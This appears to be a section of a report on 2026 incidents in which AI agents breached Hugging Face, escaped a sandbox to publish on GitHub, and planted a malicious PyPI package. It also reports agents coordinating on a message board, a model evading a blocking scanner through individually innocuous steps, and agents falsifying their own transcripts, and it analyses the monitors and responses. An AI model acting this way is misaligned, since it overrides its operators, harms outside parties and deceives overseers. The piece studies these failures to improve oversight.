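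Faulty tasks contributed to two of the three incidents. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. At OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing the unsolvable tasks would be an easy precaution, but it might not have prevented the attack. Agents also work longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to discover a message board. Some of AISI's agents went beyond their task even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

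### Permitted steps that did harm together

OpenAI had trouble during the same months with another internal model, which can work on a problem for very long periods without a person. A small number of staff were using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. After a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model tried to evade the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone.

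In another episode, the model had instructions to post its results only to OpenAI's Slack. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub as a submission to a public competition. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but others had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

A stateful rule can catch a harmful sequence only if someone has foreseen it. OpenAI therefore paused access to the model and built a separate monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and turned observed failures into new tests.

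OpenAI evaluated the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new system caught "considerably more" of the harmful actions and that every miss was low severity. However, it gives no numbers, and the model did not always try the same action again in the replay. The severity ratings are also questionable, because one miss was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end if it had not timed out.

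OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a failure the monitor missed might have gone unnoticed. The monitor's first version also interrupted users too often, and OpenAI has been adjusting it without publishing a false-positive rate.

By August, OpenAI was extending this kind of monitoring to its training runs and evaluations, including the models' written reasoning. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI revised the system after studying the incident, so the system is being judged on an attack its designers already knew about. The alert would also have helped only if someone had acted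 on it.

### Why discovery took so long

The operators learned of the attacks at very different speeds:

| Operator | Actions against outsiders in the incident | Operator found out | What alerted the operator | What recorded the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9–13 July | 20 July | Unusual activity on its own systems | Transcripts, the message board and Hugging Face's logs |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | Its own review, after OpenAI's disclosure | Transcripts |
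| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | Unusual data leaving a test system | Transcripts and network monitoring |

AISI had the shortest delay. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm, although the first unsanctioned action had occurred three days earlier. The alarm came from general security monitoring because AISI had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran.

Anthropic already had the evidence in its stored transcripts but had not looked for it. When it reviewed 141,006 runs, it found the three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six, so the review had to cover every run. None of the three affected organizations had raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic reached before publishing its account had not noticed the intrusion.

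The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but did not know whose agent it was. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found that the agents held credentials that Hugging Face knew had been stolen.

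OpenAI did not lack warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI's own report dates them:

- **Around 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.
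- **5 July:** after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the package service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

In this case, the monitoring worked better than the response. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it stopped until it understood what the agents were doing, the attack two weeks later would probably not have happened.

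OpenAI now sends its most severe alerts to staff at any hour and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building tools that stop a test automatically if nobody answers. The new procedure would have addressed the mistake of 27 June only if the system had rated that alarm as severe. It will also be hard to sustain if most alarms are false, and OpenAI has not published the share that are.

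Investigators also need records that the agents cannot falsify. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, they found that agents had falsified parts to show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they saw were small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if nobody altered the stored log but it contained a misleading command. Records of what a command did, like those Tether collects from the operating system, would help investigators detect when the logged command differs from the one that ran.

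### Harmful actions that a check did stop

Automated checks blocked some harmful actions during these incidents. Inside Hugging Face's systems, access controls denied one agent's request for stored secrets, although other agents obtained secrets there. OpenAI's network boundary blocked a direct connection, but this only delayed the agent. PyPI's security system removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but the package had already run on 15 machines. The clearest success came in AISI's tests, where a person reviewing a proposed change rejected the malicious code.

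This short list doesn't show that runtime checks rarely work. The testers had turned off many of the checks that might have stopped the agents, so these incidents could not include many successful blocks. Blocks are also less likely than breaches to become public. A breach has victims who may investigate or go to the police, whereas a denied tool call leaves one line in a log that nobody outside the company has a reason to ask about. Some companies may also prefer not to publish what their checks catch, because attackers could use this to infer what the checks miss.

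Even the company may not know whether a denial prevented harm, because the blocked action might have been harmless or might have failed anyway. OpenAI gives an example of 7 denials in 10,000 actions, but those figures do not show how many of the 7 would have hurt anyone.

Published incidents can't be used to estimate a check's recall, because they leave out most of the successes and many of the failures. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

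Such logs would be more useful if they also included blocked actions. The invented airline could sample its denied payments each month, recreate each one in the test copy of its service and let it run with the check switched off. The denial prevented a real loss if the money reached someone the airline did not owe, and was a false alarm if the passenger was entitled to it.
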